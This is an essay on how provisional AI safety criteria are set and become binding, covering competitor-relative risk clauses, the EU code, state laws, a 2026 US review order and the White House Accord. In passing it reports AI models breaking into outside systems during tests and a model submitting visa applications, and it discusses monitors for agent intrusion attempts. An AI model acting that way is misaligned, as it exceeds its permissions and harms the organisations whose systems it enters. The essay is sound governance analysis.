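Anthropic's 2023 policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would then loosen its own restrictions, but only in consultation with governments. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the exception grew. From October 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own models would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

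Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, turns this reasoning into a procedure. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it concludes that the whole industry is imposing a high level of risk, and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, its risk report has to cover four additional subjects:

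1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
2. how much that comparison affected the decision
3. what good would come of continuing
4. what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The report must still analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they contribute only a small share of the total. Readers would therefore learn how dangerous the company thought its models were, which a comparison alone could hide. But the policy sets no level of absolute risk above which Anthropic may no longer use the comparison to justify proceeding.

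Anthropic's commitments about competitors can also raise its standards. The first applies only to models that have crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay its own work until it does. This commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that case. A second commitment is easier to trigger. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

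The company uses both a fixed and a moving baseline in the same document. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons keeps the AI models of 2023 as the baseline, but when it decides whether to proceed despite high risk, it may consider what competitors are doing at the time. A model could therefore cross the threshold when compared with 2023 models and still go on sale because of what competitors are doing by then.

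### Adjusting to a competitor

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, added a section on marginal risk. It allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model that reaches one of the framework's two risk levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. The full clause adds that OpenAI would share information to support the claim that its safeguards were more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

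The requirement to stay more protective limits how far standards can fall. If every company followed OpenAI's rule, the one with the weakest safeguards could never use the rule to weaken them further, because no other company's safeguards would be weaker. A company that ignored the rule could still weaken its own safeguards, which would allow all the others to lower theirs further.

These clauses could now apply in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If a competitor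 had an equally capable model without such monitoring, it would avoid that overhead, and the April 2025 clause would give OpenAI grounds to consider reducing its own monitoring. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, so the clause may change.

Williams and colleagues, who work at GovAI, counted 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, they were:

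| Company | How other models enter its policy |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It may lower security for a model if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | A model is critical only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | It considers the help a model gives beyond available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | It considers the help a model gives beyond other public research and tools, which might include models |

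Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and a criminal group could use either one to carry out an attack. Read literally, Meta's definition makes neither model critical, because if one were unavailable, the group could use the other. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a miner who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the miner would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

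### Whether one developer's restraint matters

There is a serious argument for taking competitors into account. In the drift example, suppose the successive systems are AI models from different companies, and the riskiest one available sets the risk to the world. Seven models have already raised the risk from 1 to 1.95. If the eighth company cancels its release, the risk stays at 1.95 instead of rising to 2.14, so the company would give up its whole product to prevent about a sixth of the total increase. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In version 3.4, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

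Yet each of the previous seven companies could have made the same argument. The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition obscures this difficulty, because the risk from a competitor's model is unavoidable for Anthropic but not for the competitor. If two companies each treat the other's risk as given, each company's model is acceptable because of the other's. The criterion is then circular, and both models meet it however high the risk actually is.

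Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could erode. In a race to the bottom, one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow. In a "boiling frog" pattern, many companies make small concessions, each defensible, and nobody tracks their combined effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of "risk creep". Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's aircraft had killed more people.

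How much a company's safeguards matter depends on what attackers would do without its model. Suppose a large AI service blocks 99% of attempts to misuse it, and a smaller competitor blocks 80%. Attackers make 1,000 attempts on the large service and 100 on the smaller one, so 10 + 20 = 30 succeed. The large service then cuts its blocking rate to 81%, still above its competitor's. If the attackers stay where they are, 190 + 20 = 210 attempts now succeed, seven times as many. But if they had all already moved to the smaller service, 220 of their 1,100 attempts would succeed both before and after the change. Whether OpenAI is right to claim that an adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk therefore depends on whether attackers switch services.

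Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers would always choose the more dangerous model. Attackers may not know which model that is, or may find it hard to run. They could also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone. To make the comparison, a company has to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, when it often struggles to judge its own. Competitive pressure gives it a reason to rate its own safeguards generously and its competitor's harshly.

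The argument from competitors mostly fails for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS*, which calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, imagines a badly run laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. It would have about an 11% chance of starting one within a year, and two such laboratories would have a 21% chance if their accidents are independent. The second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first, so it would be unacceptable even under a marginal analysis. The same holds for an AI system that might escape its developer's control. Marginal risk is small only where an existing dangerous model already gives attackers what they need. Anyone whose policy relies on marginal risk should have to establish that this is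 true for each kind of harm.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Companies may sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify them, base them on measurable levels of ability and include a safety margin. A developer can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*.

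The test comes in two parts, both in an appendix that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. A model can serve as a reference for a given risk if:

- it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office
- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards
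- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to resemble the reference. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference likely to make the new model materially more dangerous. The developer has to explain these judgements in its report to the AI Office and allow for uncertainty when making them.

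If a model qualifies, its developer is exempt from three requirements. The developer need not give outside researchers free access to the model after release. It can skip the independent evaluation before release, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), and it need not publish summaries of its safety work on the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These exemptions seem right for a slightly smaller version of a thoroughly tested model, because repeating every test would take evaluators' time away from new and more capable models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the clause as one of those that keep the code focused on the frontier.

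The code repeats Congress's 1976 decision in one respect, which is that a model can become a reference because it was already on sale when the rules came in. This should do less damage than it did with medical devices, because the developer can't use an older model as a reference if it has reason to think that model dangerous. Abilities have also grown so fast that few new flagship models will score as low as any model from early 2025, so the exemption will mostly help developers of smaller models.

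The drafters also covered a case that 510(k) leaves open, in which a reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that it was more dangerous than anyone thought. The developer of any model that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. Under a similar rule for medical devices, after the recall of a hip implant, the makers of later implants whose clearance relied on it would have had to justify them again.

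The code would allow drift if a "similarly safe" model could itself become a reference, because the negligible margins could accumulate. Ten successive increases of 2% would raise the permitted score by 22%. The better reading is that such a model can't become a reference, because a newer reference must have completed the full assessment. The six-month rule supports this reading by describing the skipped steps as parts of that assessment, so a model that skipped them has not completed it. A developer could reply that it completed everything the code required. The AI Office could prevent this argument by confirming the strict reading, under which every "similarly safe" model must be compared directly with one that completed the full assessment.

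The code makes it hard to use a competitor's secret model as a reference. A developer counts as knowing enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the parameters. For any other model, the developer would have to show that it knew enough. This removes much of the guesswork that Williams and colleagues criticise in company policies.

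The rule for security is looser. The code exempts a model from its protections against theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes some sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one, and nobody can take the free one back. But when one company publishes a powerful model, every company with a weaker model is freed from the duty to protect it. The rule also compares "capabilities" in general, so it could exempt a model that is weaker than a public one overall but better at designing pathogens. The code would be safer if it required the comparison to hold for each dangerous ability separately.

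Williams and colleagues think the code leaves unclear whether a company may also point to competitors when it decides which *safety* measures, as opposed to security measures, it needs. A signatory may choose its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code does not expressly forbid a criterion such as "no worse than the market leader". But the signatory would have to justify how that criterion ensured that the risk was acceptable, and it could hardly do so by citing the leader's conduct alone.

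### Setting the limit first

Ziosi and colleagues describe how, in established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept at the planning stage and later compares its findings with that limit. This order keeps the findings from influencing the criterion. A company that uses competitors' latest models as its baseline can't set the limit in advance, because it doesn't know what competitors will release. It therefore learns its limit at about the same time as it learns whether it would benefit from a higher one.

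AI developers may have turned to comparisons because they have few other ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking AI abilities to those levels. Many companies leave their limit implicit, so outsiders can infer it only from actions such as delaying a release or restricting access.

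*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of leading developers and finds many of them only weakly connected to evidence. Even a precisely worded threshold can leave the baseline unspecified. One threshold set by the AI company Magic is met if its model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. If other models have already cut that cost fivefold, a Magic model that halves the remaining cost would meet the threshold on a pre-AI baseline but fall far short of it on a post-AI one.

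Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the harm itself with a *Bayesian network*, a model that breaks a risk into linked steps, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. They illustrate it with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. In a much simpler version with invented figures, a gang sends 100,000 emails, filters let 10% through, and 1% of recipients fall for them, which makes 100 victims. If AI makes the emails more convincing and 3% fall for them, there are 300 victims. If AI also improves the filters and only 5% get through, the number drops to 150.

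Each of these figures is open to dispute, and some would be little better than guesses, especially for attacks that have never happened. But the result is a number of victims, which means the same thing whatever other companies have released. A government could set a limit of 120 victims before anyone ran the calculation, and the limit would not rise when a competitor released a more dangerous model.

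## How do voluntary and temporary criteria become binding?

Governments have seldom set a limit of that kind for AI. More often they give legal force to an existing document, such as a company's safety policy, an industry code or a published framework. Customers, insurers and judges can have a similar effect without any new law. In 2026 the US government also showed that a review described as voluntary may not be optional in practice. It announced a voluntary review of powerful models in June, and within six weeks it had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and cleared one of OpenAI's for launch.

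### A company's own promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Under both laws, developers still decide most of the commitments in their frameworks.

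Under SB 53, a company that promises outside tests before every release but skips them for one release in ten breaks the law, while a company that promises no outside tests and carries out none does not. This is so even though the first company tests far more. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, and xAI had softened its wording even before SB 53 passed. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. This separation at least lets the company keep publishing its more ambitious goals.

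SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

In an early dispute over wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the California law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether the company had complied. Ambiguity that matters little to a developer in a voluntary policy may therefore be a defence once the policy is enforceable.

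The duty could become nationwide. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the blueprint relies on measurements and definitions that don't exist yet. The government would develop them later with the firms it wants to measure, so Congress would be enacting a deferred criterion.

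### A code in place of a standard

The EU's AI Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. In August 2025 the Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed the code as an adequate way to do this.

Signing the code has practical advantages, though it doesn't give a company the formal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may ask other companies for more information. It also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

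Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both may comply in some other way, but the Commission's guidelines suggest that such companies compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. Even a company that rejects the code may therefore organise its evidence around it. The drafters of the eventual standard will be writing for companies that have already built their procedures to fit the code and will probably ask for as few changes as possible.

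### A reward for following a framework

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as passed, gives a company a defence if it finds and fixes a violation itself and otherwise complies with a recognised risk management framework. The law names two, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company may also use another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its contents, so the 2024 text illustrates the approach but may not reflect companies' current duties. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 has a similar defence based on NIST's guidance for generative AI.

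NIST wrote its framework for voluntary use and let each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Colorado's defence made the framework unwise for companies to ignore, but set no limit on the risk they could tolerate. A company could therefore follow the framework carefully, set a high tolerance for biased decisions, and still claim part of the defence.

The Colorado text refers to the latest version of each named framework, so the criterion stays up to date when NIST or the international standards bodies revise their guidance. Those revisions can also change what the law means in practice without a vote in Colorado. The phrase "nationally or internationally recognized" creates a circular problem also seen with credit rating agencies, because a new framework may struggle to gain recognition until the law rewards companies for using it.

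### Customers, insurers and courts

Commercial pressure can make voluntary criteria binding without a statute. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes the consultant Craig McDonogh on the voluntary review that the White House announced in June 2026. McDonogh predicts that such a practice will become expected, then standard, then mandatory, especially if a model that skipped the review later causes harm. The law firm Taft likewise tells developers in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that participation may become an industry norm. Consultants and law firms earn money from clients who prepare early, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism.

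Insurers have better information than most customers, or will in time. The start-up AIUC offers insurance for AI agents and a certification called AIUC-1. It has joined the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, in an offering that combines AIUC-1 with a standard audit of security controls (SOC 2). According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the offering includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. If certified agents cause as many losses as uncertified ones, the insurer loses money and has a reason to change the test. Claims provide evidence independent of the certification process, but until enough of them arrive, the insurer has to price the risk largely by judgement. In the meantime, a discount for certified customers may persuade others that the certificate works before anyone knows whether it does.

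In negligence cases, courts also treat common practice among companies as evidence of whether the defendant took reasonable care. The best-known limit on that reasoning comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt an available precaution.

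Under Hand's rule, a court could find that every leading AI developer had tested too little. A court could instead follow the traditional approach to medical negligence, which largely lets doctors' customary practice define due care. The health chatbot firms in the opening section could then defend their 500 questions as customary practice. Hand's rule is better for a young industry with a handful of leading firms, but judges would have to assess precautions that experts dispute.

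### An order with no definition

The US government turned to pre-release review because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic announced it in April 2026. In May the administration reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to assess their models before release, PPC Land reports. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days with the most capable models. Industry objected, and the order President Trump signed on 2 June gave it 30 days. The 30-day period seems to reflect bargaining more than an estimate of how long a thorough review takes.

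The review applies to "covered frontier models", but the order's full text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not define the term. Officials are to "determine the threshold" using a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides after consulting other officials, and developers receive the results "as appropriate".

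A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies, and may help choose the partners that get early access. Another clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that, without a defined standard, a developer can do little to challenge a finding that its model is covered. The executive order also states, as such orders usually do, that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order voluntary in form but says it builds significant institutions, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-run review period. Such institutions can outlast the policy that created them. Once the NSA has a benchmark, staff to run it and a record of results, a later government can make the review compulsory with very few changes.

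Officials could keep a cyber benchmark's test questions secret and still publish what kind of ability counts, how they decide and how to appeal. Secrecy is defensible because a published benchmark would show attackers which skills the government worries about, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold.

### From a request to a licence?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for wide release.

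The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licence, though none would alone. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. The Center sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers, which makes their agreement voluntary in name only. It wants Congress to write an open process into law, with disclosure and access to the courts. The Center is a liberal critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, has also described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

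The administration's position rests on the text of the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI. Some developers may also have cooperated willingly. PPC Land cites an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations who expected leading companies to take part mainly to avoid stricter rules later.

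On the wording alone, the administration has a point. The disclaimer covers only what "this section" of the order authorises, and export controls rest on separate law, so Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models without contradicting the order. But the disclaimer therefore protects developers much less than it appears to. A company deciding whether to refuse a voluntary review has to consider all the government's powers, including those the order doesn't mention.

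Two cases in one summer are weak evidence for a permanent system, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center can't show that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic, though a company that had watched a competitor lose its main products two weeks earlier would hardly need a formal warning. The comparison with licensing is too generous to this system in one respect, because a normal licensing law states the standard and lets applicants contest a refusal.

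The missing definition was due by August, and on 4 August officials presented the finished framework to leading developers at the White House but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks" was clearly defined. If "state-of-the-art" means comparable with the best current models, a model could drop out of the framework when a better one appeared.

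Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework appears to leave out *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Some smaller companies that develop them fear that customers will prefer closed models with a form of government approval, in which case the review would influence the market for models it doesn't cover.

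### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. It followed months of disclosures about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

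1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and sees that problems are fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

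*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The Accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the presidential adviser David Sacks treated the Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

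It may bind them legally as well as morally. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and since the 1990s it has used this power against firms that broke their privacy promises. A developer that advertised its audits and then obstructed them might face a similar case. Nobody has tested this argument on the Accord. But the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that Trump set up in October to deal with AI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

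The task force soon moved beyond the text. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force's first "action" came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. By mid-October it was telling developers to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

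On 3 December the task force agreed dates with the companies, including SpaceX, which had replaced xAI after acquiring it. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each is also to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a meeting of its board committee by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

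### Auditing a company's intentions

When leading AI companies made an earlier set of promises to the White House in 2023, Seamans, a management professor at New York University, asked what criteria outside testers would use to decide whether a product was safe. Under the Accord, the criterion is that the controls should operate "as intended". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly said the aim was confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). On this reading, the auditor judges the company against its own intentions.

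Suppose two developers each run software that watches for AI agents trying to enter other people's systems. The first developer intends its monitor to catch 95% of attempts, and the second intends 70%. An auditor stages 200 harmless attempts at each company. The first monitor catches 170, or 85%, and the second catches 150, or 75%. Bad luck can't plausibly explain the first result, because a monitor that caught 95% of attempts would miss about 10 and this one missed 30. The auditor should report that the first company's monitor is not operating as intended and that the second company's is. A reader who saw only those conclusions would trust the second monitor more, although it caught fewer attempts.

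The same audit becomes useful if the auditor publishes both the target and the result. Readers can then see that 85% is better than 75%, ask why the second company aimed so low, and compare both figures with next year's. An auditor can also check whether a control exists outside the policy document, whether staff switched it off during a busy week, whether they fixed the faults they found, and whether the board received bad news as well as good. These checks are worthwhile because developers have already found that agents broke into outside systems months before anyone noticed.

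One of the Accord's requirements comes closer to an outside criterion, because whether a model entered another organisation's system without permission depends on what that organisation allowed, not on what the developer intended. Auditors could count and report such entries. However, the December statement refers to models entering systems in "unexpected" ways, and a developer that had come to expect some break-ins could read that word as excluding them.

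Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, notes that the Accord also doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help to design the controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both would gain from rules that favour established firms, but they are right about competition. If the developer chooses the auditor, the criteria and the scope, an auditor who insists on a harder test can expect to lose the work.

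Rules for auditors would not supply the missing criterion. A SOC 2 audit shows one way to supply it. The company designs its own controls, but the auditor judges them against criteria that the AICPA has published for everyone. Those criteria are general enough that two companies can meet them in very different ways, but a company can't pass just by setting itself modest goals. The signatories could write a similar document for AI at their regular meetings. The minimum standards due in January could also serve as one if the six companies agreed on a common set, but the White House describes the standards as "internal".

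### Why an early choice can stick

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economist Paul David, is the classic account of how an early choice persists. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. Each new typist or machine made the layout more useful to everyone else who had chosen it. Retraining was expensive, and an office could gain little by changing alone. David called such a process *path-dependent*, meaning that its outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on which option is best.

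Economists say an option has *increasing returns* when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. W. Brian Arthur modelled this mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A simplified version of his model shows how this could work for safety tests.

In a simple model, firms choose one after another between test A and test B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each firm values its favourite 6 points more than the other. Each firm also gains 1 point for every earlier firm that chose the same test, because auditors know the test and customers accept it. A firm that prefers B will therefore choose A if A has at least 7 more earlier users than B. Once A has that lead, every later firm chooses A, whatever it prefers. If firms arrive in random order, one test gains a 7-firm lead after 49 firms on average, and the two tests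 are equally likely to gain it.

Coordination of this kind also explains why New York copied California's definition of a frontier model.

Sunk costs work differently. Suppose a testing system costs £100,000 to set up and £10,000 a year to run, and a better one costs the same to set up but only £5,000 a year to run. A new firm should choose the better system. A firm that has already paid for the old one would have to spend another £100,000 to save £5,000 a year. That firm has good reason to keep the old system, since it already works and switching would take 20 years to pay off.

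In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis challenged David's example. They found little reliable evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was faster, and argued that if a much better option existed, someone would usually find a way to profit from the change. A criterion in AI assurance may likewise last because it is good enough, and anyone who blames path dependence should first show that a better one was available at a reasonable cost. The argument about profit is weaker where the benefits of a change go to the public, because no developer can earn much by persuading its competitors to accept a stricter limit on everyone's risk.

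### What lasted and what disappeared

If path dependence explains how criteria become binding, the criteria that lasted should be those that other people had built on, and those that disappeared should have had few outside users. The cases so far mostly fit this pattern.

| Criterion | Who had built on it | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Employers, courts, software toolkits | Each federal agency, for itself | In federal use since 1978, now losing official support |
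| "Nationally recognized" rating agencies | Brokers, investment funds, other regulators | The SEC for its own rule, Congress for the statutes | Stayed in the brokers' rule for 38 years |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | California, then New York | The president for the federal order, each legislature for its own law | Federal use ended after 15 months, state use continues |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | The company's own engineers | Anthropic | Kept when the company rewrote its policy in 2026 |
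| Anthropic's promised ASL-4 evaluations | Almost nobody | Anthropic | Dropped after 18 months |
| 90 days for government review | Nobody | The White House | Cut to 30 days before the order took effect |

Legal force doesn't determine which criteria last. The federal computing threshold had legal force, but it ended when a president revoked it. The four-fifths ratio will probably survive in the fairness toolkits, which have no legal force.

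Whether a criterion was copied into other rules separates the cases better, because each copy adds another body that has to agree to a change. When the federal order disappeared, the 10<sup>26</sup> figure survived in state laws, which a president can't simply revoke. Coordination between legislatures kept it there. Sunk costs explain little here, since developers had spent almost nothing on complying with the federal threshold. At Anthropic, sunk costs mattered more than coordination. The company had already built and improved its ASL-3 filters, so they cost little to keep, whereas the ASL-4 evaluations would have been a new expense with an uncertain result. ASL-3 may instead have lasted because it was the better-designed commitment, and one company's history can't settle which mattered more.

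The quality of the evidence behind a criterion seems to have mattered less than one might hope. Statistical criticism did not dislodge the four-fifths rule, nor did it prompt the rule's later withdrawal. That withdrawal is also the hardest case for path dependence, because a determined government could still remove the rule's official status after nearly half a century of users, records and trained specialists. Arthur's model describes firms choosing freely among options, and nobody in it has the power to abolish one. The theory is better at predicting continued use, but it remains to be seen whether the four-fifths rule will stay in use.

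These comparisons probably exaggerate how often stopgaps last, because temporary rules that people dropped within a year usually leave few records, and historians are drawn to the ones that caused trouble for 30 years. Six well-documented cases can suggest which conditions matter, but they can't show what share of provisional criteria become binding.

The White House Accord so far resembles the criteria that disappeared. Six companies have signed it, no statute refers to it, and the next president could ignore it. That could change quickly in 2027, once each company has written its minimum standards and hired an auditor to check them. A common standard would then require up to six companies to rewrite their procedures. Any customer or insurer that had accepted the first audits, or any state that had accepted them in its laws, would also have a reason to prefer the companies' original standards.

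## When is a provisional criterion justified, and what keeps it open to revision?

The companies that signed the White House Accord are due to have minimum standards by the end of January 2027, before anyone can reliably measure much of what those standards will cover. Waiting for better science would leave auditors with nothing to check. But a poor first standard helps only if somebody can find its faults and correct them before too many people depend on it. The history of the thermometer shows that people can correct a poor standard in this way. Risk managers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have reasons to doubt that AI companies are doing so.

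### How thermometers corrected each other

Early thermometer makers faced a circular problem. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms, and checking that requires an accurate thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang traces how scientists dealt with this.

Even the marks on the scale were uncertain. In 1776 the best thermometers disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils, as Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, an essay on Chang's book. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Steam at standard pressure turned out to be a steadier reference than boiling water.

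A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at 0°C and 100°C can still disagree at 50°C. In the nineteenth century, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature.

1. Regnault provisionally accepted the existing marks and the existing types of thermometer.
2. He compared thermometers of one type that differed in something that shouldn't matter, such as the glass around the mercury or the density of the air in an air thermometer.
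3. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different glass disagreed by more than 5°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other.
4. He concluded that air thermometers were the more trustworthy type. Later physicists used gas thermometers to connect Lord Kelvin's theoretical scale to real measurements.

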